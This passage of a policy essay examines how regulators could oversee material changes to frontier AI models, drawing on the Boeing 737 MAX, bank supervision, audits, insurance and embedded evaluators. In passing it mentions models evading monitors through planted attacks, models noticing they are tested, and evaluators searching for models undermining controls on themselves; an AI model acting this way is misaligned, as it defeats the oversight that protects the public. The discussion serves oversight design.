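The last two matter most for safety, so it would be a mistake to base permits only on what is easy to measure. But a condition such as "the model must be aligned" is unenforceable. A regulator can sometimes replace it with several narrower conditions. It could require the developer to catch 99% of planted attacks, keep the model off the internet, and stop the run if the model mentions more than a set number of times in its reasoning that it is being tested. Meeting these conditions would not prove that the model is safe, but a breach of any of them would be clear enough to justify stopping the run.

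### How conditions fail

A company under deadline pressure may ignore a condition. Months before the July intrusions, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously but recognizes that it needs to move faster.

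Regulators can also give in to pressure to waive conditions, especially when a company has thousands of expensive chips sitting idle. A law can make this harder by requiring the regulator to put any waiver in writing, with reasons and an end date. It could also forbid waiving a few conditions, such as those that keep a model contained during its first tests.

The other common failure is that the evidence arrives after the hold point. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, with a checkpoint every 30 days, and a full set of tests takes 20 days. The results from the first checkpoint arrive on day 50. If training continues while the tests run, the developer completes two-thirds of the second stage before anybody knows whether it should have started. Pausing for results at the first two checkpoints would lengthen the run to 130 days.

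The regulator could instead have the developer save a version of the model on day 10 and test it while training continues, so that the results are ready for a hold point on day 30. By then the model will have trained for another 20 days, so the pass mark has to allow for what it has learned since. This works if the model improves steadily, but if its abilities can jump, the regulator has to choose between leaving the chips idle during testing and letting the run continue without knowing what the model can do.

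## Relying on auditors and delegated certifiers

A regulator that wants evidence at every hold point needs specialists to check it, but most of these specialists work for developers or a few outside evaluators. Aviation regulators have a similar shortage, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its checking. That arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, a changed version of an aircraft the FAA had already approved.

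### How the FAA approves a changed aircraft

An aircraft maker holds a *type certificate* for each approved design. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the maker must apply for a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft. Most new versions of airliners involve major changes that don't meet this threshold, so the maker applies to amend the existing certificate.

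The FAA then has to decide which year's safety rules apply. Under the *changed product rule*, set out in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the change and any area of the aircraft it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The maker can use older rules if the change isn't significant, or if meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if it replaces the aircraft's general configuration or method of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

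The FAA (2000) adopted the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly altering old ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) adds that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product, and explains that the applicant evaluates the change and its effects rather than the entire aircraft. This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on someone correctly identifying everything the change affects.

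An AI regulator could adopt the same starting point. If it approved a model in 2027 and the developer updated the model in 2029, the update and everything it affected would have to pass the 2029 tests.

### Manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work. A large manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs comply with the rules. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff.

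The FAA chooses which decisions to keep for itself. It is supposed to keep those about the new and risky parts of a design, so it has to know which parts those are. Much of that information comes from the manufacturer.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update to an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger, more efficient engines sat higher and farther forward on the wings. Amending the old certificate was cheaper than certifying a new design, and airlines wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so it had a financial reason to present the differences as small.

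The new engines tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, required readings from two kinds of sensor and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for one of the two kinds of sensor. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the plane was flying normally.

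This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020.

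Parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but the group that decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that Boeing had extended it to low speeds. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

Official reviews found several other failures:

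- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete system. Some of them hadn't kept up with the changes to it. The FAA knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate, and the panel saw signs of undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.
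- The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, with results he called catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found that none had told the agency.
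- The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX's design complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if a compliant design could result in two crashes in five months, the regulatory system was broken. An AI developer could similarly follow every step of an approved procedure and still release a dangerous update.

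Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the FAA had begun deciding how closely to examine it, and that timing is the part of the case that matters most for AI. Suppose a regulator lets a developer's own certifiers review a new browsing tool because the tool can only read web pages. If the developer later lets the tool submit forms and make purchases, the regulator should have to decide again whether to delegate the review.

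Delegation has also worked well for long periods. Major American airlines had no crash with many deaths between early 2009 and early 2025, and manufacturers' staff had made many of the safety findings for those airlines' planes. The 737 MAX is stronger evidence against delegating decisions about something the regulator doesn't yet understand than against delegation in general.

### The reforms

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. For critical new features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates a finding. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their employers from interfering with that work.

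In 2024, an expert panel created under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against members who raised concerns.

The joint review had also recommended that regulators judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft, and the Act told the FAA to revisit the changed product rule. Progress has been slow. According to an addendum from the FAA (2026), the agency chartered a committee on the rule in April 2024 and received 14 recommendations that December. Working groups then continued to work on basic matters such as definitions, examples and when compliance is impractical. AI regulators should expect that a bad definition of a material change could take years to correct.

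### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a sound result for one part can be misleading. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but leave a model's weights exposed on an internal server. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

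The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal a dangerous ability |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the systems' internals, training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Whether the company's tests can be reproduced and it followed its release rules |
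| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Whether major decisions are sound, as the company makes them |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Whether the company is actively deceiving its auditors |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment.

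An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed what went wrong with MCAS, because auditors at that level mostly accept the company's statements and can't detect differences between its documents and its practice. An AAL-2 audit has a better chance of detecting them, because the auditors interview staff, rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. But they look only at samples, and the audit isn't designed to uncover deliberate concealment.

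The most useful idea for a change regime is that an audit should list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings should lapse when those assumptions stop holding, as with an approval that lists the facts it was based on. This would stop a dangerous change only if the law also barred the developer from operating without a valid certificate.

### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would give private bodies a formal role in regulation. Under some, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, traces the idea to several sources. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed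 private regulators. Dean Ball proposes "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his approach into model legislation.

Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than agencies do, and that competition pushes them to keep their methods current. The first claim is plausible, but competition is harder to rely on because a developer may prefer the least demanding verifier, and the people at risk have no say in the choice.

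Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that verifiers should test the models themselves and compares this to crash-testing a car. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one.

The proposals disagree on what should happen when a model fails. According to Fathom, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have the verifier alert state and federal attorneys general, who could ask a court to stop a deployment. A dangerous update might already be in use while they prepared the case. Anthropic's framework, the only one that comes close to approval regulation, would let the government block or deter deployment. OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors.

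All of these plans need a standard to verify against. A government can require that a model not cause a catastrophe, but somebody has to turn that requirement into tests and pass marks. If each verifier writes its own, developers will be able to choose between standards as well as verifiers.

### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of large frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each year, they must hire an independent third party to check whether they complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and reporting, including the requirement to follow their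 own published framework.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted version, so they may not see the details they need to judge a serious finding.

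California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

| Law | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Criteria, due by January 2028, for designating expert IVOs | Any duty to use one, and any shield from liability |
| AB 1405 | A public registry; from January 2029, only registered auditors may check AI controls needed for compliance with state law | Any new duty to undergo an audit |

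California's SB 813 does not require anyone to engage an independent verification organization to develop or deploy AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but the final law drops it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since Fathom reports that Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May.

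AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. The final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited activity within the past 12 months. It also requires reports to disclose gaps in the evidence. The enacted law stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they work on the audit, whereas an earlier draft banned auditors from taking one for 12 months afterward. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job with the developer within days of finishing a favorable report.

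### Checking the procedure or judging the change

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own process or whether a particular change is safe. To check the process, the auditor compares records with rules to see whether the company ran the tests its framework requires, whether the right person approved the release, and whether anyone overruled an objection. To assess safety, the auditor has to examine the changed system, decide which tests matter, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

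A company can comply with its safety framework and still release an unsafe update. Suppose the framework requires 200 cyberattack tasks before each release, and the company runs them all. An auditor would find full compliance even if the update had given the model a dangerous ability that none of the tasks measured. A company can also break its framework by skipping a required test on a harmless update.

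The Illinois audit mainly addresses the first question. Developers there define for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the auditor can check whether a company applied its definition but has no clear power to reject a bad one. AB 1405 likewise covers audits of controls that state law requires. California's designated IVOs are supposed to have expertise in assessing risk, which is closer to the second question, but the criteria refer to systems "in operation", not updates awaiting release.

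Auditors who report once a year can't assess monthly changes before they take effect. If they report on 2028 at the end of March 2029, the January 2028 update will already be 15 months old and the December update more than three months old. The developer may have replaced both.

What an annual audit can do is test whether the company's system for handling changes is reliable. It can look for changes that staff wrongly classified as minor, tests they ran after the decision, or objections that disappeared from the record. Suppose a developer made 60 changes in a year and skipped a required test for three of them. An auditor that examined ten at random would have only a 43% chance of including at least one of the three, because

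1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.43

If it examined 30, the chance would rise to 88%. Software logs could let the auditor quickly check all 60 for a missing test, leaving more time to judge whether the tests were any good.

Outside certifiers could judge individual changes before release, but thorough reviews take time. One sample conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* comes from a three-week evaluation at AAL-1. If a developer released updates monthly, a review of that length would leave about a week for everything else, and an AAL-2 audit would still be running when the next update replaced the one under review. It would make more sense to reserve outside review for changes above a set threshold and use the annual audit to check that the developer was applying the threshold honestly. AAL-3 would allow auditors to follow major decisions as they happen, but at that level their work would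 be close to continuous supervision.

### Developers could choose lenient auditors

The essay from AI Frontiers argues that most IVO plans have a basic flaw, because the developer typically chooses and pays the organization that certifies it. The rules against paying for a particular result only partly solve this. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. This year's fee doesn't depend on its findings, but the $45 million it hopes to earn over the next nine years might. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could ruin a specialist firm.

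There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects what they report. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, usually hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

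Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so rechecking will work less well for AI. But the incentives are similar, and an auditor of AI can more easily slant a judgment because no simple measurement can contradict it.

### Compulsory insurance

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have reason to investigate properly. It could also set conditions in the policy for material changes. For example, a developer wanting to give its model access to hospital systems might have to notify the insurer and pay a higher premium, or accept a limit on what the model could do there.

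This is an attractive way to handle frequent, moderate losses, which insurers can measure and price, but it works less well for catastrophes. Suppose an update doubles the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The insurer's expected loss rises by $10 million a year, while society's rises by $500 million. A premium based on the insurer's expected loss would reflect only 2% of the added risk to society.

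Insurers also lack loss records for AI like those they use to price car or fire insurance. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, which suggests that some insurers would prefer not to cover it. If the law requires insurance and no insurer will sell it, insurers can in effect veto development. If the government then covers the largest losses, insurers have less reason to check what they insure. American nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, but they still need the NRC's approval for risky changes.

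### Making auditors independent

The Gujarat study supports having the regulator assign auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest a pool of firms that are assigned work according to their expertise. For AI, the regulator might choose at random among the qualified auditors. Random assignment would also make it harder for officials to pick a friendly or hostile auditor for political reasons. However, the pool may be very small at first, and some of its members will have worked for the developers they examine.

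Changing who pays auditors would also help. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the regulator could pay auditors from it. According to Fathom, Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, and think public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests. After comparing nine American auditing regimes, they estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of government staff. They call the estimate rough and didn't measure how well any of the regimes worked. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can have final responsibility without knowing what it is approving.

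If auditors were liable for careless work, they would risk more than losing a client. But a firm with 50 employees can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, and the threat of ruin might drive good auditors out of the business or make their reports too narrow to rely on. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices. A workable compromise would shield auditors from liability for honest mistakes but not for negligence or concealment, and would revoke their licenses for either.

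The regulator also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could repeat a random sample of AI audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

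## Supervising the developer continuously

An auditor usually sees a developer's work once a year, or when a large change comes up for review. Supervisors of the largest banks and nuclear plants follow each company all year. They have a standing right to information, decide for themselves what to examine, and can delay or reverse some of the company's decisions. Under this kind of supervision, most changes need no application, which would suit a developer that updates its models every month. But supervisors can also find a problem and fail to act in time, as they did before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

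### What supervision adds to approval

When a company applies for approval, the regulator mostly judges the evidence in the application, whereas a supervisor can ask for almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Financial regulators make firms keep business conversations on company email and phones so that supervisors can review them later. A supervisor of an AI developer would want whatever the developer's safety team relies on, such as test results, records of a model's reasoning and logs of how staff use the model.

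In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills presents supervision as a way to manage the risks of frontier AI without unduly stifling innovation. His 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by the information-gathering powers and significant discretion that governments give regulatory staff. Staff need discretion as well as these powers because they could not read everything a large company produces and must choose where to look. Wills would also let supervisors prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a model, or order changes to it.

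Supervisors also get to know one company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. The NRC gives its resident inspectors offices at the nuclear plants they oversee. Being on site matters less when the work is mostly digital, and British bank supervisors tend not to be based at the banks they supervise. AI supervisors could also work remotely most of the time, but they should examine model weights on the developer's premises, because a second copy elsewhere would give thieves another target.

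Continuous supervision is expensive, and only the nuclear industry and the largest banks are fully supervised this way. It makes sense where accidents can do great harm and there are few companies to watch. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. If three to six American companies are at the frontier, matching the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels would take 45 to 120 supervisors, although finding that many qualified people would be hard.

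Supervision also suits an industry where danger can arise between releases, as it did in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, makes an argument close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies.

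AI supervisors would have no measure of risk as widely accepted as a bank's capital ratio. This favors giving them discretion, since nobody can yet write good fixed rules. But companies could also dispute their objections more easily, and a supervisor who expects a dispute may wait for more evidence before objecting.

### How a material change would surface

Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures. Supervisors also regularly meet people at the bank, from board members to specialists, and examine a few subjects in depth each year. They usually start by assessing whether the bank manages its risks well, and look at the underlying data if something seems wrong.

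Here is how that might work for a developer that wants its coding agent to run experiments on the computers that train its next model:

1. In March, an engineering manager mentions the plan at a regular meeting. The developer hopes to start in April.
2. The supervisor asks how the team became satisfied that this was safe, and requests the test results.
3. The results show that the monitor caught 194 of 200 planted attacks. The supervisor asks about the other six and learns that five involved small edits to training code, which is what the agent would be working on.
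4. The supervisor objects. The developer agrees to have a person approve every edit and to start on a separate, smaller cluster.
5. The agent starts work in May, and the supervisor receives a weekly count of the edits that people rejected.

The developer never files an application. The supervisor can ignore routine changes and concentrate on the one test result that matters, whereas banks' applications to change their capital models largely determined what the ECB's specialists worked on.

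However, this depends on the supervisor hearing about the plan. Say a developer makes ten material changes a year and the supervisor has a 95% chance of noticing each one in time. If those chances are independent, the probability of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A supervisor can tolerate that for changes that are easy to undo. For the most dangerous changes, the law should require the developer to announce the plan, so that failing to announce it is itself a violation.

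### Government examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a federal version of this system. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Some federal staff would test models, and a separate oversight team, based on the Federal Reserve's, would examine each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, and examinations that a company never ran the tests.

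The examiners would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers might eventually take over some of the work of checking that developers follow their frameworks, but they would never assess the frameworks against the federal standards, a check that has no equivalent in the Illinois audit.

ARI's rule on material changes covers only the automation of AI research. Developers would report every quarter on how much of this research they have automated, and would have four business days to report a material shift they discover between those reports. The filings would include figures such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work and the share of their output that people check. If a developer discovered on a Monday that the autonomous share of computing power had jumped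 from 20% to 45%, it would have until Friday to report the change, which would already have happened. Weakening a filter on a public chatbot wouldn't require this filing.

For other changes, the examiners would rely on scheduled reviews, incident reports and whistleblowers, so they might learn of a change only after it was made. ARI could close much of this gap by requiring advance notice of a short list of planned changes. The quarterly figures would still be useful, because automation can increase gradually without anyone making a decision that looks like a material change.

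If examiners saw an imminent danger that the standards didn't cover, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would give the job to private evaluators instead. He thinks the government lacks the expertise, that agencies are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that evaluators already have the trust of the companies' safety staff. He also thinks putting government officials inside private companies is too intrusive. ARI would address the shortage of expertise by giving the government special hiring and pay powers. Leicht is probably right that evaluators could start sooner, but he acknowledges that they would have little authority. The government would still have to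 decide what to do if they found something alarming.

A voluntary version of this began in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted on these promises at different speeds.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers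 employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

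OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. The terms support him:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
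- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for attempts by models to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may speak only to authorized employees whom OpenAI selects.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
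- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

The table compares these arrangements with supervision by officials.

| Arrangement | How the outsiders could learn of a planned change | Power to stop it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Regular meetings, reports, and a right to demand documents | Legal orders | Very little while the bank is healthy |
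| ARI | Examinations and incident reports | A 72-hour order, then a court | Safety frameworks and an annual summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff | None announced | METR's reports, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed records and selected staff | None announced | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and safety documents | None announced | One report, on released models only |

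Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News. The access may be similar, but METR has it only because Anthropic agreed, whereas a bank inspector has a legal right to it and works for an agency that can order the bank to change course. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The evaluators can embarrass a company, which may be enough to change a decision, but probably not when a competitor is about to release a better model.

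### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology companies and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a critical *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

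Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank would cope if customers withdrew money. In May 2022 they criticized its risk management, and in August they downgraded their rating of its governance. They also began drafting an agreement that would require improvements, but hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks had.

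One of the bank's mistakes was to change a risk model that showed it was taking too much interest-rate risk. In April 2022 it began assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which lowered the calculated risk even though the bank still held the same bonds. The Federal Reserve's reviewers called the new assumption poorly supported. An AI developer could similarly change how it scores a dangerous-capability test after its AI model fails.

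Once customers lost confidence, there was no time left for supervision to work. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

According to the review, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were too deliberative and kept gathering evidence in a culture that favored consensus. They had the information and legal powers they needed, so broader access wouldn't have solved the problem. But looser rules for banks of its size and a policy of less assertive supervision had made it harder for them to act. The bank also wasn't among the giant banks that get the most intensive attention.

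The evidence for supervision in general is better. In a 2020 study, the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that weren't the largest in their districts. The more closely supervised banks' loans were less risky, and the banks didn't grow more slowly or earn less. So supervision seems to reduce everyday risk, but its record is weaker when supervisors have to confront a successful company quickly.

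An AI law could make delay harder by setting deadlines. For example, if a developer didn't resolve a serious objection within ten working days, the change would have to wait until the supervisor agreed to it. But automatic rules also have limits. American law requires supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed well above them because the bank didn't have to count most of the losses on its bonds.

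### Capture, secrecy and uneven treatment

Regulatory capture happens when officials start to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Some officials hope for a well-paid job at one of these companies, while others come to share a company's outlook after years of working with its staff. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that the New York Fed's staff were too deferential, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

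Wills's paper lists several remedies. Supervisors could switch to overseeing a different company at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job with one they had supervised. Agencies could review each other's work and assign one official to argue against the team's view. These are sensible, but rotation removes people just as they have learned how a company works. A long wait before joining a developer might put off the specialists a government most needs, unless it paid them well or compensated them during the wait.

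Private evaluators are at least as exposed to capture. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Leicht thinks that capture is a bigger problem while developers can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be more critical.

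Companies speak more openly when supervisors promise confidentiality, but the public then can't tell whether the supervisors are doing their job. The Federal Reserve released many of its letters to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. ARI would publish annual summaries and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review each part of the system before that part's nine-year term ended. An AI law could go further by giving an inspector general the full record and requiring publication of each objection after a fixed delay, with technical secrets removed.

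Companies can also use confidentiality to limit what their own staff tell outsiders. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. A supervision law should protect employees who answer a supervisor's questions, since much of what supervisors learn comes from informal conversation.

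Discretion can also lead to uneven treatment. One team might let a developer use a monitor that misses 3% of planted attacks, while another team objects to a rival's monitor that misses 2%. The risks might really differ, or one team might just be stricter. Bank supervisors address this with *horizontal examinations*, which study the same question at several banks at once. AI supervisors could run the same planted attacks against every developer's monitor and explain in writing why they reached different decisions. Developers should also be able to appeal to officials outside the team, partly because a supervisor could be too harsh as well as too lenient.

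### When supervision can replace approval

Supervision can replace approval when early failures would do limited damage, the developer can reverse the change, and the supervisor is likely to hear about it beforehand. The first two conditions also describe the changes that suit a plan approved in advance. Most monthly updates to a hosted assistant would meet all three. If the supervisor misses an update that makes the assistant worse at following instructions, the weekly figures should reveal the problem, and the developer can restore the old version.

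For irreversible changes, such as publishing a model's weights, the developer should still have to apply and wait for written approval, because a supervisor might miss the plan or spend a month deciding whether to object.

Supervisors also need a formal power to stop changes that aren't on any list. Without it, a developer could ignore their objections. ARI's emergency order would help, but a court could extend it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would be hard to show if the developer had withheld the relevant test results, and officials who expected to lose in court might wait for more evidence, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

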